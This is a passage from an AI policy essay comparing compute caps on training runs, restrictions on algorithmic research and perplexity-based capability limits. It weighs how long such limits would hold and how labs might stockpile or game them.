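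A limit would probably last longer than this if past gains depended on scale, because developers under the limit couldn't use the methods that help only in larger runs. The same capability would take 7.2 years to fit under the limit if efficiency doubled every 13 months, as Forethought calculates for a fixed 10^18 FLOP, and 10.2 years if efficiency grew 1.57x a year. Forethought therefore thinks a limit on training runs would be more effective than people have assumed, and would reduce the need for the much more controversial ban on research.

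This argument is reasonable, but a limit on the size of each run doesn't stop researchers from learning. None of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue used more than 10^24 FLOP in its published experiments, so it would be unwise to assume, when setting a limit, that it will last ten years.

The opposite policy, letting compute grow while holding back algorithms, looks harder. Forethought's example is AI 2040, a plan that would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. As runs grew, scale-dependent methods would become too powerful for developers to overlook.

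Another option is to limit what models can do instead of how much compute they use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Better efficiency wouldn't weaken such a limit, because a model that predicted text too well would break it however little compute it had used. But developers might cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, so it would comply with the limit.

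They worry more about what happens to research under such a limit. Labs would still have a reason to look for better algorithms, and would accumulate methods they weren't allowed to use fully. Those methods could leak to other developers, or a lab could apply them all at once if the limit ended. Three years of threefold annual gains would compound to a 27-fold jump in efficiency. Despite this worry, they support the proposal, but would prefer to limit algorithmic research as well.

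The size of that jump depends on how much labs can learn without large runs. If they had to practise at the frontier to improve their methods, a limit on models would also stop most of the learning, and labs would have few unused methods to apply once the limit ended. If small and medium-sized experiments are enough, the stock of unused methods would grow almost as fast as before. Methods that help only in very large runs are an intermediate case, because researchers could predict their value from smaller runs but couldn't confirm it until the limit ended.
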